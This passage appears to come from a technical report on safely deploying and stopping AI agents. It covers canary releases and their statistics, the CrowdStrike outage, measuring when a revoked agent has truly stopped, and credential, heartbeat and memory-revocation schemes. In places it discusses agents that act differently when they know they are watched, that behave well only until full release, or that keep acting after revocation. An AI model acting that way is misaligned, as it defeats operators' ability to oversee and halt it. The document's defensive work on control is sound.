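Another option is to hand the sessions to the old version, but the old version may be unable to read what the new one saved, or may repeat steps the new one has already completed. Lonkar suggests keeping a recovery package with the earlier configuration, details of memory formats and tool versions, and any steps needed to convert stored data. Gupta and colleagues recommend making every action tool idempotent, so that repeating a request has no further effect. A second request for the same refund then pays nothing, provided the system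 recognises it as the same request. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires a tested rollback before full deployment.

A crash during the canary stage can leave the wrong version running. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICAN-DEPLOY* with a simulated robot arm controlled through an AI planner. They made the software that supplied the monitoring figures fail in 50 canary runs, and the system returned to the old version every time. When they removed the code that triggers rollback after a crash, the new version stayed active in all 50 runs, even though the canary had ended.

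ICAN-Deploy is designed mainly to keep a robot's certified identity unchanged during an update. A certificate may refer to a hash of the robot's software, and ordinary canary tools change that hash, so the operator may have to certify the robot again. ICAN-Deploy calculates the hash from the robot's policies, other fixed settings, and the names of its abilities, such as "grasp", but not their version numbers. The hash stayed the same throughout 100 canary cycles. In a comparison system that included the version numbers, every cycle produced three different hashes.

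This result follows almost directly from leaving the version numbers out of the hash. Qin and colleagues warn that "identity invariance is not behavioural invariance", since a new grasp could use more force under the same hash. Each canary stage also lasted only 30 seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about detecting faulty behaviour. An operator using this method still needs another hash that covers the exact versions, to match test results to the software that ran.

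### How many clean runs are enough

Canaries are good at finding common faults. If a fault affects 5% of runs, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 runs is 99.4%. Rare faults take much longer. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

p ≈ 3/n

If a company sees no failures in n runs, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, Lonkar's simulation had no harmful acceptances in 3,000 campaigns, which gives an upper limit of 0.0998%, just under 1 in 1,000. The table shows how long it would take to rule out various failure rates with 100 canary runs a day.

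| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed | Time at 100 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 82 years |

At this pace, a 48-hour canary gives 200 runs and can exclude only failure rates above about 1.5%. If those 100 runs a day are 1% of the company's work, a full release means 10,000 a day. A failure rate just below 1 in 1,000, which a clean 30-day canary can't exclude, would cause nearly 10 failures a day. A single failure during the canary raises the number of runs needed to exclude a 1-in-1,000 rate from about 3,000 to about 4,700. These figures assume that the company notices every failure. If its monitor catches only half of them, the company needs about 6,000 runs without an alarm to exclude the same rate.

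Runs are often not independent. If 3,000 runs come from 300 customers with 10 runs each, a customer whose account triggers a fault in one run may trigger it in all 10. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per customer and ρ is the correlation between runs from the same customer. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180. Lonkar recommends sampling by customer or session when their runs are related.

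Harm that takes time to notice reduces the evidence further. If customers take up to 14 days to notice a wrong address, a 30-day canary ends with complete results for only its first 16 days. That leaves 1,600 runs and an upper limit of about 1 in 530. The company would have to wait until day 44 for complete results on all 3,000 runs.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

An update from the security company CrowdStrike shows what can happen when a release has no stages. The update crashed Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released it at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

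CrowdStrike already staged releases of its sensor, the program that runs on customers' computers. Its own staff received each new version first, followed by early adopters. But it did not stage the configuration files that tell the sensor which behaviour to look for, and the faulty update was one of these files.

The fault had existed for months before it caused a crash, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). A new type of file had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The company's tests and the four files of this type released in March and April accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. A file released in July required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read data that did not exist and crashed Windows.

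A canary would probably have passed the four earlier files, because nothing in them triggered the fault. It would very likely have caught the July file, since crashed computers are easy to notice. If CrowdStrike had first sent that file to a random 1% of the machines it eventually affected, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the sensors were online again. CrowdStrike has since started sending these files to a canary group first and then to gradually larger groups, waiting at each step to collect data.

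An agent's prompt, memory and permission rules are also configuration, and a company could easily update them without the checks it applies to a new model. Updates to safety rules need the same care as a new model. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a separate component that checks an agent's planned actions, so operators can correct a safety rule without replacing the agent. The paper still recommends releasing each correction in stages, with a digital signature and a way to reverse it. Staging an urgent correction leaves everyone outside the canary unprotected for longer. A canary lasting a few minutes might be enough to reveal a crash, but not a rule that wrongly blocks one customer in 1,000.

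### Failures that a small release may not reveal

The main objection to canaries is that they are weakest against some of the most serious failures, such as deliberate attacks. An attacker who knows about the canary can wait for the full release. The 3/n rule does not bound this risk because future attacks are not a random sample from the same work as the canary's tasks. Operators can have testers attack the canary and measure how often they succeed, but real attackers may use methods the testers did not try.

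Other failures appear only at scale, when many agents compete for computing capacity or read one another's work. In the handover experiment by Zhao and colleagues, both agents broke the policy in the same run four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Load tests and a gradual rollout help, since a fault that needs 200 agents may appear at 20% of traffic instead of at full release. But each increase creates conditions that the previous stage did not test. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* adds that new tools and user habits can make earlier results outdated, so monitoring has to continue after the rollout.

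A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is watching. Zhao and colleagues found a simple form of this. When they mentioned the safety gate in the agent's prompt, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 tasks, more than expected from logs made without the mention. When they did not mention the gate, its behaviour was consistent with the logs. This shows that information about oversight changed what the agent did, but not that the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

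A canary has an advantage over an artificial test because its customers and tasks are real. Small releases can reveal unexpected behaviour, as OpenAI's limited internal release of a long-running model did. The operator can keep the canary's prompt and tool names the same as in the full release to avoid giving the agent clues. Special limits, such as a missing refund tool, may still reveal to the agent that it is in a canary. Applying the same limits to part of the control group makes the comparison fairer but does not hide them from the agent.

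A canary release cannot detect a model that behaves well throughout the canary and changes only after full release, however large the sample. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to bound the risk from agents that recognise oversight. The operator has to guard against such a model with controls that stay in place after the rollout, such as narrow permissions, caps on actions and a fast way to stop every session.

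## When has an agent actually stopped?

A fast way to stop every session is useful only if the operator can tell when the stop is complete. A change the agent requested earlier may still be waiting in a queue after the control software has confirmed the command, the agent's process has ended and the servers have begun refusing its credential. Revocation-to-stop latency is therefore measured from the revocation command to the commit point of the agent's last effect.

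### Where the clock starts and ends

In the customer-records example, the engineer withdrew the faulty version's credential at 09:25:30, and a queued edit reached the database 40 seconds later. The table lists more invented events from the same stop.

| Time | Event | Seconds since decision | Seconds since command | Seconds since acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:25:00 | The engineer decides to stop the version | 0 | | |
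| 09:25:30 | She sends the command | 30 | 0 | |
| 09:25:31 | The credential server accepts it | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| 09:25:32 | Her screen shows a confirmation | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| 09:25:34 | A session sends its last successful request | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| 09:25:35 | Every server now refuses the credential | 35 | 5 | 4 |
| 09:25:41 | The last agent process exits | 41 | 11 | 10 |
| 09:26:10 | The queued edit commits | 70 | 40 | 39 |

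Depending on the start and end points, the company could truthfully report that this stop took 1 second or 70.

If the clock starts at the decision, the measurement includes the half-minute before the engineer sent the command. The harm calculation already includes that delay in decision time, so it would be counted twice. Starting the clock when the server accepts the command would leave out delivery delays, such as a minute spent waiting behind other traffic.

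Of the end points, the confirmation on the engineer's screen is the weakest evidence that the agent has stopped. Lane (2026) points out in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* that under the internet standard for revoking tokens, a server sends the same success reply even if the token never existed. A process exit shows only that one program has ended. The agent's last request and the moment every server refused the credential both came too early, because the queue had its own login and was still holding the edit.

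*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a benchmark for text that makes web agents halt, uses another end point. It counts an agent as halted when its planner issues a stop action, or when the agent refuses to continue and makes no further progress on the task in up to three retries. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model obeys, but it doesn't cover requests the agent has already sent.

### Work that outlives the success message

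Santos-Grueiro (2026) showed in *When Does Authorization End?* that real server software can truthfully report that a revocation succeeded and still carry out an action afterward. In one test on Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of servers, Santos-Grueiro paused a request to create an object just after it had passed the permission check, then deleted the permission. Kubernetes refused new requests, but when the paused one resumed, it created the object in all 30 trials.

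Another test used the messaging system NATS. After a command to delete the stored messages, NATS reported that no messages were stored, pending or awaiting acknowledgement. But in all 30 trials, a program that had already received one message went on to publish the result. The NATS counts were correct, but they did not cover the program's unfinished work.

Kafka, which passes streams of records between programs, reported that it had deleted a permission while one of its servers was still applying the old rules. That server accepted a forbidden record in all 10 trials. Even after every server had applied the deletion, a request that had already passed the permission check could still write its record.

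Santos-Grueiro deliberately held work back in these tests, so they show that late effects are possible but not how often they happen. For Kafka, he also built a gate that blocks new requests under the old permission and reports success only after earlier ones have finished. It let no forbidden records through in 10 trials. The median wait was 18.6 milliseconds (range 7.7 to 49.6), measured only from when Kafka reported the deletion complete. When the server restarted, the gate reported success a median of 5.26 seconds after the restart. The full version of the gate reduced the traffic Kafka could handle by 15% to 19% in a small test deployment.

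### What the operator has to observe

The last committed effect is the best end point because the harm calculation depends on it. If the company instead used the 5 seconds until every server refused the credential, it would enter a stopping time one eighth of the true one. Consequences that follow a commit don't lengthen the stopping time, so an e-mail that the mail server accepted at 09:25:34 counts as committed then, even if it reaches the customer a quarter of an hour later.

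To measure this end point, the operator needs the commit time of each effect from the system that received it, because the agent's own log records only what the agent requested. The operator also needs to know whose authority allowed each effect. In the example, the database log shows the queue's login, so nobody could trace the edit to the faulty version unless the queue passed on the session's identity. The clocks also have to agree, since a two-second error is large when the whole stop takes five seconds.

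The hardest part is confirming that an effect was the last one. At 09:27:00, the company has seen no edit for 50 seconds, but another could still be pending. Until the company can rule that out, it knows only that the revocation-to-stop latency is at least 40 seconds.

Some measures therefore end at confirmation. Lane describes "Revocation Completion Time", a metric proposed by Michał Piszczek, which runs from the central decision to revoke until the operator has confirmed that the last path can no longer use the authority. The operator has to list the gateways, regions, queues and other systems the figure covers. Even 99% coverage is not enough if it leaves out the payment system.

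Zhan and colleagues also use confirmation when testing their system for containing faulty agents. The system confirmed containment a median of 0.18 seconds after the alert, and within 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs. They separately count effects that occur between the alert and the confirmation. If the confirmation is sound, the last effect must have come before it, so reporting the times of both shows how long the agent actually took to stop and when the operator could know it had stopped.

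### A protocol for proving that authority has ended

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang) sets out how an operator could establish that no more effects are possible. In its first example, two tasks, A and B, each have their own authority but share a remote worker, a program that carries out queued jobs. Task A makes a reservation with an outside provider and queues a job to complete it. The operator then cancels A and receives a confirmation, revokes A's token and sees A's process exit. All the usual signs suggest that A has stopped, but the worker can still pick up the job and complete the reservation. If the reservation were for a refund, the provider would pay the customer after the apparent stop.

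Shutting down the worker would prevent the payment but would also stop task B, which is legitimate. Leaving it running could let A's job continue under B's permission. The protocol has to block the late payment without stopping B.

The **cut** happens when the operator records in a central ledger that A's authority has ended. Each grant of authority has a version number in the ledger, called an epoch, and the cut retires the current one. From then on, nobody can use that epoch to issue credentials, delegate work or widen permissions. The cut also fixes the lists of systems to check and messages still in transit. It does not stop work that already has permission, so the queued job could still commit.

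Each receiving system then installs a fence that rejects anything arriving under the retired epoch. The system puts requests and the fence in a single local order, so it's clear whether each request came before or after the fence without comparing clocks on different machines. The system must produce a receipt for each relevant effect it accepted before the fence. Khan compares these fences to the fencing tokens and epoch counters already used in distributed systems such as ZooKeeper.

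A fence works only if the system checks authority at the moment of commit. Checking only when the agent prepares a request would miss a withdrawal between preparation and commit. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had already fixed. In 12, the approval never covered the action that took place, and in the other five, it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

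**Messages in transit.** Two systems can correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identity. The sender records that it sent the message, and the operator needs a matching record that the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it or it expired. If the recipient accepted it, the operator must also account for the resulting job. Comparing the total numbers of messages sent and received is not enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

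If either authority A or authority B is enough to permit a job, the job can continue under B when A ends. The system must make a fresh authorization decision, confirm that B is still current, and change the authority in one step without altering or widening the job. If the job needs both A and B, it cannot continue after A ends.

The protocol then gives one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every system on the list has a fence, and the operator has accounted for every earlier effect, job and message. The retired authority can produce no further effects in those systems.
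- **Not quiescent:** there is evidence of a remaining problem, such as an open job, a message without an outcome or an effect that a system accepted after its fence.
- **Indeterminate:** there is no proof of a remaining problem, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

A stop with both a known problem and missing evidence is "not quiescent", because the known problem takes priority. A timeout, a series of failed retries or the agent's own claim to have stopped cannot change either negative verdict to "quiescent".

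The verdict covers only the systems on the list. If the company forgets to list a scheduled job at an outside provider, it could receive a valid certificate while that job continues to act. Santos-Grueiro's method has the same weakness, because it can reject a poorly supported description of a system but cannot detect a path that nobody included.

Quiescence can also be stricter than the operator needs. Santos-Grueiro would allow remaining work to finish if it can produce only effects the application still accepts. For example, a request to merge reviewed code could continue if the system guaranteed it would merge exactly the reviewed version. This exception is of little use when the operator suspects the whole agent, and so has reason to reject everything done under the agent's authority.

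### What the tests of the protocol show

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol with 17 cases, and each ended as they had specified.

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation confirmed, but no cut or fence | 2 | Late effect accepted |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Late effect accepted; not quiescent |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Late effect rejected; quiescent |
| Restart, or a process with outdated information | 2 | Late effect rejected; quiescent |
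| Work switched to another current authority | 1 | Work continued; quiescent |
| Two effects accepted before the fence | 1 | Both had receipts; quiescent |
| Open job, or message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| Missing fence, or system that cannot be inspected | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Invalid evidence, insufficient authority or conflicting requests | 4 | Rejected |

The first three rows give the most informative comparison. In each, a separate process scheduled the work before the intervention, confirmed the cancellation and then attempted the effect. Only the fence prevented the effect. On its own, the cut stopped the old authority from spreading but did not block work already under way.

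A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results. The researchers then corrupted the records in 44 ways, recalculating the digital fingerprints so that the false records looked internally consistent. The program rejected all 44, including one that made a message appear to have been sent after the cut.

These tests check only the protocol's logic. They used a local file as the ledger and harmless test records as the effects, with no network or outside provider. The results therefore don't show how long a bank, mail service or cloud provider would take to install a fence, or whether a real provider's records are complete, as the protocol assumes.

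### When evidence is missing

Missing evidence must not count as a stop, because a finished agent and a delayed one can look the same. An outside system that cannot list its remaining work, block old authority or confirm a final outcome may have nothing left to do, or it may hold a job that will run tomorrow. Everything the company can observe is the same in both cases. Zhu and Wang prove that no method limited to those observations can recognise every real stop without also accepting some false ones.

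The operator cannot guarantee a finite stopping time for such a system unless the system enforces an expiry date on all remaining work, which sets an upper limit. Otherwise, the company should report the stop as indeterminate and name the system responsible. An hour without an observed effect is some evidence of a stop, but it does not rule out effects in the second hour.

Zhan and colleagues found that delayed evidence can be a sign that harm occurred after an alert. When they spread a workflow across 63 simulated sites on two machines, records reached the central controller 52 to 91 seconds late. The controller classified all 22 runs as indeterminate rather than contained. In 21 of them, at least one harmful effect committed after the alert.

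*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes the same problem with gateways, the programs that check an agent's calls before passing them to its tools. A gateway that has not received the revocation keeps accepting the old authority. Across 60 valid tests, agents produced 145 effects after the cut-off when the revocation was delivered selectively and none when it was delivered normally. Each of the paper's four verdicts (complete, partial, indeterminate and violated) applies only to a stated set of gateways and calls over a stated period of observation.

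Under this strict standard, one unreachable provider can leave a stop indeterminate permanently. This need not delay the response, because the fences at the other systems still work and the operator can isolate the unreachable provider. But the company should find out before the rollout which providers can confirm a stop, and limit what the agent can do through the others.

### Seconds, effects and the AEGIS draft

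A latency in seconds does not show how much the agent did in that time. Suppose each of the 50 sessions in the example makes 6 edits a minute, or 5 a second together. About 20 edits go through in the 4 seconds after the command, and the queued edit brings the total to 21. The stop took 40 seconds, but nearly all the edits came in the first 4. Emptying the queue faster would greatly shorten the latency but prevent at most one edit.

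The count alone would also mislead, because it would not show that an edit arrived 35 seconds after the servers began refusing the credential. That edit could have overwritten the work of staff who had started repairing records in the meantime. The company should therefore report both figures, along with how busy the agent was, because an idle agent produces no effects after the command even if the stop works poorly.

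*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the delay before a revocation takes effect. A faster agent can perform more unauthorized operations during that delay unless each permission has a cap. Even with caps, an agent with several permissions can perform more operations in total than any single cap allows. Piszczek also weights the number of actions by their average irreversible impact, but leaves that factor out when nobody can estimate it honestly.

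A published limit can still omit important effects. AEGIS's *AIAM-1* (2026) is version 0.1 of a specification from a small project, not an established standard. It requires implementers to publish a maximum propagation time, which may not exceed 60 seconds for an emergency stop, or kill switch. They must make the figure measurable and auditable, and they may not queue a kill-switch command behind ordinary work.

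This is more useful than a vague promise of fast revocation because the start and end points are clear. But the measurement ends when every checkpoint refuses the revoked authority, so the company's figure would still be 5 seconds if the queue delivered the edit an hour later. The draft requires checkpoints to reject actions they have received but not yet carried out, and to reconsider actions awaiting approval, but a checkpoint may no longer be able to do either once it has passed an edit to an outside queue.

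Sixty seconds is also a long time for a fast agent, since one that makes 100 changes a second could make 6,000. The draft states that a revocation must apply to every action that has not yet committed, but acknowledges that it can reach checkpoints at different times. The maximum limits that gap but doesn't remove it. AEGIS leaves revocation across several organisations' systems to a later version.

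### Stopping, rolling back and compensating

Stopping an agent prevents further effects but does not undo earlier ones. In the example, the wrong addresses remain in the database after the queued edit commits. AEGIS likewise states that revocation must "prevent the next action, not undo the last one." Zhu and Wang consider a stop valid even if a payment that a provider accepted before its fence settles afterwards.

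Rolling back to an earlier version or saved state also does not undo changes in outside systems, and restarting from a saved state can repeat them. Zhan and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, an agent-building framework that can return a workflow to a point before a fault and run it again. The healthy work usually finished, but LangGraph repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions. If those actions had been payments, the recipients could have received the money twice unless the payment system recognised the repeats.

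Compensating means repairing an earlier effect with a new action. A repair needs a separate authority, because working fences would block it under the withdrawn one. The operator should count and check repairs separately from the agent's late effects. A repair can cause new harm, for example by restoring an old address after the customer has entered the correct one.

Some effects cannot be fully repaired. The company can send a second e-mail to correct the first, but the recipient may already have read the first or acted on it. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats a forbidden effect as a violation even when someone later compensates for it. A successful repair reduces the lasting damage, but it does not change when the last effect occurred, so the company should still report the same latency.

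## How quickly does withdrawing credentials take effect?

In the customer-records example, every server refused the agent's credential five seconds after the engineer withdrew it. Real delays range from a fraction of a second to three days, depending mainly on how the receiving system checks credentials. Work that passed the check before the servers began refusing the credential can still commit afterward, so this delay is only part of the revocation-to-stop latency.

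### Why a revoked credential can keep working

Many systems use self-contained tokens. The issuer writes the agent's permissions and an expiry time into the token and signs it, so any server with the issuer's public key can check the token by itself. This is fast and works during an outage, but a server that never contacts the issuer cannot detect that the token has been withdrawn. *HDP* (2026), a design for recording which person authorised an agent, requires seven checks, which cover the expiry time, the signatures and the session but not revocation. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that a valid signature and expiry date do not prove that a credential is still in force. The server needs a live answer or a sufficiently recent signed status record.

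Status records go out of date too. The authorities that issue digital certificates publish lists of the ones they have revoked, and a server may rely on its copy until the next list is due. *zk-X509* (2026) reports that this period is typically 24 hours, and up to 72 for some Korean authorities. In that paper's identity system, certificate holders supply the list, so a dishonest holder could present an older one that is still valid but predates the revocation.

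Large services also keep copies of their permissions on many machines, and a change reaches some copies later than others, as in Santos-Grueiro's Kafka test.

Credentials can also keep working after the one they came from is revoked. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, has a revocation standard, RFC 7009, that lets a program ask the issuer to invalidate one particular token. Zhu and Wang note that revoking that token does not necessarily end other tokens or stored jobs that came from it. The references in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* list a separate proposal, Global Token Revocation, as still a draft in February 2026.

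Revoking everything connected with a token can stop agents that still have valid authority. For example, a sub-agent may have received authority from two parents, only one of which is faulty. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking individual delegations instead of the whole credential. The sub-agent stays active if it has another valid source of authority and otherwise stops, even when the delegations cross company boundaries.

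### The remedies and their worst-case delays

Operators can shorten the delay in several ways. The table gives the maximum time, or number of actions, for which a receiving system could still accept withdrawn credentials.

| Remedy | How the authority ends | Worst case after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every request with the issuer | The issuer answers that the credential is no longer valid | Almost no delay, if the issuer's own records are current |
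| Short expiry | The credential runs out | Its full lifetime |
| Pushed notice | The issuer notifies each receiving system | The slowest delivery, with no limit if a system is unreachable |
| Lease | The issuer refuses to renew it | One full lease term |
| Heartbeat | The controlling agent stops sending signed messages | Validity window + heartbeat interval + clock error |
| Action-count limit | The credential runs out of actions | The full number of actions, however long they take |

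*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives typical lifetimes of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates. These are one researcher's figures, not guarantees from a cloud or identity provider. The paper also puts the delay for one type of published status list at "seconds to minutes" in one comparison and up to an hour in another. An operator therefore has to measure the delay in its own systems.

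*Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines two remedies, revocation notices and short-lived access tokens. A notice from the company's identity service destroys the agent's cryptographic keys, and the tokens don't work without those keys. If the notice is lost, the tokens still expire quickly.

Revocation is easiest when every request passes through one checkpoint. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a gateway that offered attacking agents a decoy credential and revoked any agent that used it. Three agents used the decoy, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. The gateway revoked each agent immediately after it used the decoy and denied all 58 of their later requests, while other agents kept their access. The test had only one gateway, so there was no second server that could have failed to receive the revocation.

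### Limiting actions instead of time

The faster an agent acts, the more harm it can do before a time-limited credential expires. If an agent takes v actions a second and its credential has T seconds left when it is revoked, the agent can still take v × T actions. At 10,000 actions a second, it could take 600,000 actions in 60 seconds.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed*, by Vladyslav Parakhin of Okta, compares this with a credential that is good for a fixed number of actions, n. After using them all, the agent must ask the issuer for a new credential. If the operator revokes the agent's authority after it has used k actions, it can still take the remaining n − k before the issuer refuses its request. A faster agent reaches that refusal sooner, but it cannot take more than n actions after the revocation.

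A limit on a credential's lifetime can be short without cutting off long tasks, unlike a cap on a whole session, because the issuer keeps renewing the credential while the agent is in good standing.

Parakhin tested the idea in simulations, without real agents or real networks. Time passes in "ticks", steps with no fixed length in seconds. He compared four strategies:

- **Eager:** the issuer sends the revocation to every agent at once and waits for each to confirm it.
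- **Lease:** the credential works until it expires.
- **Lazy:** the agent checks with the issuer at set intervals.
- **Count limit:** the agent must renew its credential after a fixed number of actions.

The first scenario has 10 payment agents in a three-level chain of delegation. They act at random, and the issuer revokes their authority at tick 100. In the second, a single agent updates sales records at 100 operations a tick, and revocation comes at the start. The third has five agents, one of which begins an unusual burst of 12 operations a tick at tick 50. A monitor lowers its trust score, and the system automatically revokes its authority.

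The table shows the average number of unauthorised operations in 10 runs, with the setting for each strategy in brackets.

| Scenario | Eager | Lease | Lazy | Count limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 14.9 | 29.9 (120 ticks) | 35.3 (every 40 ticks) | 32.3 (60 actions) |
| Sales records | 500 | 6,000 (60 ticks) | 2,400 (every 23 ticks) | 50 (50 actions) |
| Anomaly | 108.0 | 2,950.8 (3,000 ticks) | 10.8 (every 10 ticks) | 16.0 (100 actions) |

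The count limit has its largest advantage in the anomaly scenario, where it allowed 16 unauthorised operations and the lease allowed about 2,951, or 184 times as many. That ratio depends heavily on the settings. The lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease never expired and the agent continued until the run ended. A longer run would have widened the gap, while a 60-tick lease would have allowed at most 720 operations at the same rate.

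The lazy strategy did even better than the count limit in that scenario because a scheduled check came about two ticks after the revocation. If the revocation had come just after a check, the agent could have taken about 120 actions before the next check.

In the banking scenario, the count limit did slightly worse than the lease, partly because the agents were slow and took a long time to use up their actions. The lease also had only 20 of its 120 ticks left when the revocation came. A revocation just after the lease began could have left the agents with authority for six times as long.

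The sales scenario has no randomness, so its results only reproduce the formulas. The calculation for the lazy strategy also uses a network delay of 1 tick, although the scenario specifies 5. A delay of 5 ticks would give 2,800 operations instead of 2,400. The proof therefore supports count limits more strongly than the simulations do.

The customer-records company's 50 canary sessions each make 6 edits a minute. If their credentials expire after 60 seconds, the sessions could make up to 300 edits after a revocation. If each credential is instead good for 10 edits, they could make up to 500. If a fault made the sessions 100 times faster, the maximum would rise to 30,000 under the time limit but stay at 500 under the edit limit. A company that isn't sure how fast its agents can go could use both limits, so that each credential expires at whichever comes first.

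Count limits also have weaknesses. In the simulation, the agent keeps its own count, but a compromised agent could ignore it. A real system would have to count actions on the servers that receive them, and servers that accept the same credential would have to share a total. Parakhin also notes that a hostile agent could use its remaining actions to do the most damage. An agent that has already read 50 customer records still has their contents after the credential runs out.

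### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short signed message that a controlling agent sends at regular intervals to keep its sub-agents authorized. In Deochake's design, each sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to every request. The receiving system checks the signature with a stored public key and checks the heartbeat's age against its own clock. To stop all the sub-agents, the operator stops the controlling agent's heartbeats. The receiving system doesn't need a revocation message, so the method works even when it is cut off from the operator.

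The longest time for which a sub-agent can still authenticate is:

delay ≤ validity window + heartbeat interval + clock error

With a 30-second window, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and clocks that agree to within 1 second, withdrawing credentials takes effect within 41 seconds, the sum of the three. The 10-second interval is included because the system counts a heartbeat's age in whole intervals, so a heartbeat sent at the start of one interval is accepted until the end of the third interval after it, 40 seconds later. If the receiving system's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the delay can reach 70 seconds.

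Deochake measured delays of 39.2 seconds against a 40-second limit and 7.8 seconds against an 8-second limit. In one test with three levels of agents, the lowest level lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit, though the paper reports this as a pass.

Another test used five worker agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake shut down the agent controlling them, the workers with heartbeats made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds he observed, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour. Both groups made about four calls a second. The heartbeats shortened the time workers could keep acting but did not limit the number of calls they could make in that time, and 48 calls could do considerable damage.

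Deochake also told a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It did, but the receiving system rejected all 10 attempts. In a larger test with 49 agents arranged in four levels, all 48 below the top agent lost access within 16 seconds.

The paper's headline claim of a 90-fold improvement over OAuth is based on comparing a 40-second limit with a one-hour token that the receiving system accepts without asking the issuer. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. While the network was working, a system that checked every request with the issuer would normally be faster than one that relied on heartbeats.

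The limit also assumes that nobody steals the controlling agent's signing key. A thief with it could produce fresh heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator would have to contact every receiving system to replace the public key. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats heartbeats as one possible way to revoke a whole family of agents, and it also makes the limit conditional on assumptions about timing and signing keys.

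### Holding an irreversible action

An operator can delay an irreversible action long enough for any revocation to arrive. The delay works only if the system checks the agent's authority again when the delay ends.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe an example of a trading agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that records transactions in blocks. A new block arrives every 12 seconds. Any trade above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks, or 4 minutes, to become final, meaning the network will no longer reverse it.

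Suppose the agent requests a $50,000 trade at block 0:

| Owner revokes at | Revocation is final at | Trade can go through at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 | Block 25 | Block 64 | The ledger rejects the trade |
| Block 50 | Block 70 | Block 64 | The trade may go through first |

The owner therefore has just under 9 minutes, until about block 44, to notice the problem and decide to revoke. This limit is calculated rather than measured experimentally, and it contradicts a step in the paper's proof that assumes revoking at any point during the wait is early enough.

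In the customer-records example, the company issued the revocation command more than 21 minutes after the first harmful effect. It would have missed that deadline, even though the wait was more than three times as long as the revocation needed.

The $10,000 threshold is another weak point. An agent could split the trade into five trades of exactly $10,000, and none would have to wait. The operator would need to apply the threshold to the total over a period as well as to each trade.

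### Withdrawn rules in an agent's memory

An operator may need to withdraw outdated policies as well as credentials. Many agents keep company policies in long-term memory, and an agent with a valid credential may continue to follow an old policy after the company has replaced it. For example, the company may once have allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release and now require two, while the agent's memory still contains the old rule.

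Many memory systems mark an outdated record as revoked but keep it so people can inspect the history later. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five such systems keep these records away from the agent. They stored an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the search results to a model that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran 10 trials for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models.

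Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its default filter for expired records turned off both returned revoked records that they had correctly marked. In both set-ups, the old policy ranked above the new one in every scenario, possibly because old policies tended to use more absolute wording. The models received the text without the revocation mark, so they could not tell which policy was current.

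| Protection | Unsafe actions in the two set-ups |
|---|---|
| None | 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%) |
| Instruction to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the model's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked records before the model reads them | 0 of 1,620 trials |

More capable models were not consistently safer. Rates ranged from 15% to 60%, and the highest and lowest both came from smaller, cheaper models.

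The filter works only if the memory system has marked the old record and exposes the mark to other software. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policy change as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios, while mem0, langmem and cognee marked it in none. Zep marked it in six but did not expose the mark to the application.

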